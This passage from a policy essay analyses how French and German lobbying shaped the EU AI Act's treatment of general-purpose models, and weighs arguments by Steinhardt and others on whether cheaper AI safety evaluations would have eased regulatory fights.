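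Both France and Germany had a local company to protect. Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the German government championed Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had invested in, and that Cédric O, a former digital minister and close ally of President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying. O had said "we need more regulation" while still in office in 2022.

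Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating only the uses of AI models, and the German government took up the same argument. This suggests influence but does not prove it, since a government may want a national champion without being lobbied.

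Cheaper compliance would have been more likely to change the outcome in the EU than in California, because Mistral had only 22 employees. The Future Society assumed in its estimate for the Parliament's draft that a developer would need five extra staff for internal evaluations alone. The three governments also complained about "unnecessary administrative burdens". A 90 percent cut in costs would have weakened that complaint, though probably not their wider objection to regulating models at all.

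Negotiators solved the problem for small developers by exempting them instead. The December deal kept stricter duties only for models above a compute threshold, and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that only GPT-4 crossed it at the time. The governments had opposed this kind of two-tier system, but it suited their companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis called it "fine".

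An accepted test would have directly answered the objection to "un-tested norms". It would probably have narrowed the dispute without ending it, because the two sides already agreed on much of what developers should do but disagreed about whether the law should require it. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what the Parliament wanted in the law. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quoted another negotiator, Brando Benifei, who thought one solution was to leave the details to a future AI council, although he did not want that. Lasting safeguards would have made little difference, as the governments' paper did not mention open-weight models, even though Mistral published some.

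### What researchers and analysts have argued

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Transluce, argues in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that "we can't regulate what we can't measure", and that good practices become standard only once they are cheap. Satellite imaging made methane leaks visible, and the EU now requires satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. Machines that simulate road resistance let American regulators measure fuel efficiency consistently, which made fuel economy standards possible. Steinhardt thinks AI regulation needs similar tools, because developers still largely decide how to measure their own models and METR can spend person-months on one set of tests. He also wants technology that lets auditors examine a model without being able to copy it, which would address companies' fears about trade secrets.

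These examples show that measurement can make a rule workable, but not that the regulated companies stopped opposing it, and Steinhardt chose cases that ended well. His argument applies better to officials than to companies. Lofgren, Newsom and the three European governments complained that the science or the standards were not ready, and some researchers who wanted better regulation agreed. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical work on AI governance, warned that some rules might be impossible to follow because they relied on methods that did not exist yet. A working method would have let a bill's sponsors show that its duties were feasible, which might have persuaded an undecided legislator or governor even if it persuaded no company.

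*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* goes further and argues that safety techniques can make models more capable, much as solar power went from expensive to cheap. The direct cost in the burden identity could then become negative. If it did, developers would adopt the techniques without a law, and any fight over a bill would be about who could enforce it.

The best argument that cheaper methods would not have changed the outcome is that disputes over liability, precedent and control of the rules would have remained. Krishnan describes regulation as a ratchet, and points to finance after 2008 and aviation after the September 11 attacks. Alexander thinks the bills of 2025 were cheap to comply with, but suspects that some opponents wanted to stop the safety movement before it could win stricter ones. A cheap and reliable test could increase the fear of stricter rules, because it would make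 them easier to write and enforce. interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* recommends more funding for this kind of research, but warns that a purely "techno-solutionist" approach is unlikely to succeed.

Later events support the sceptics' view of the companies. OpenAI and Newsom both moved towards stricter rules in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, not because testing had become cheaper.
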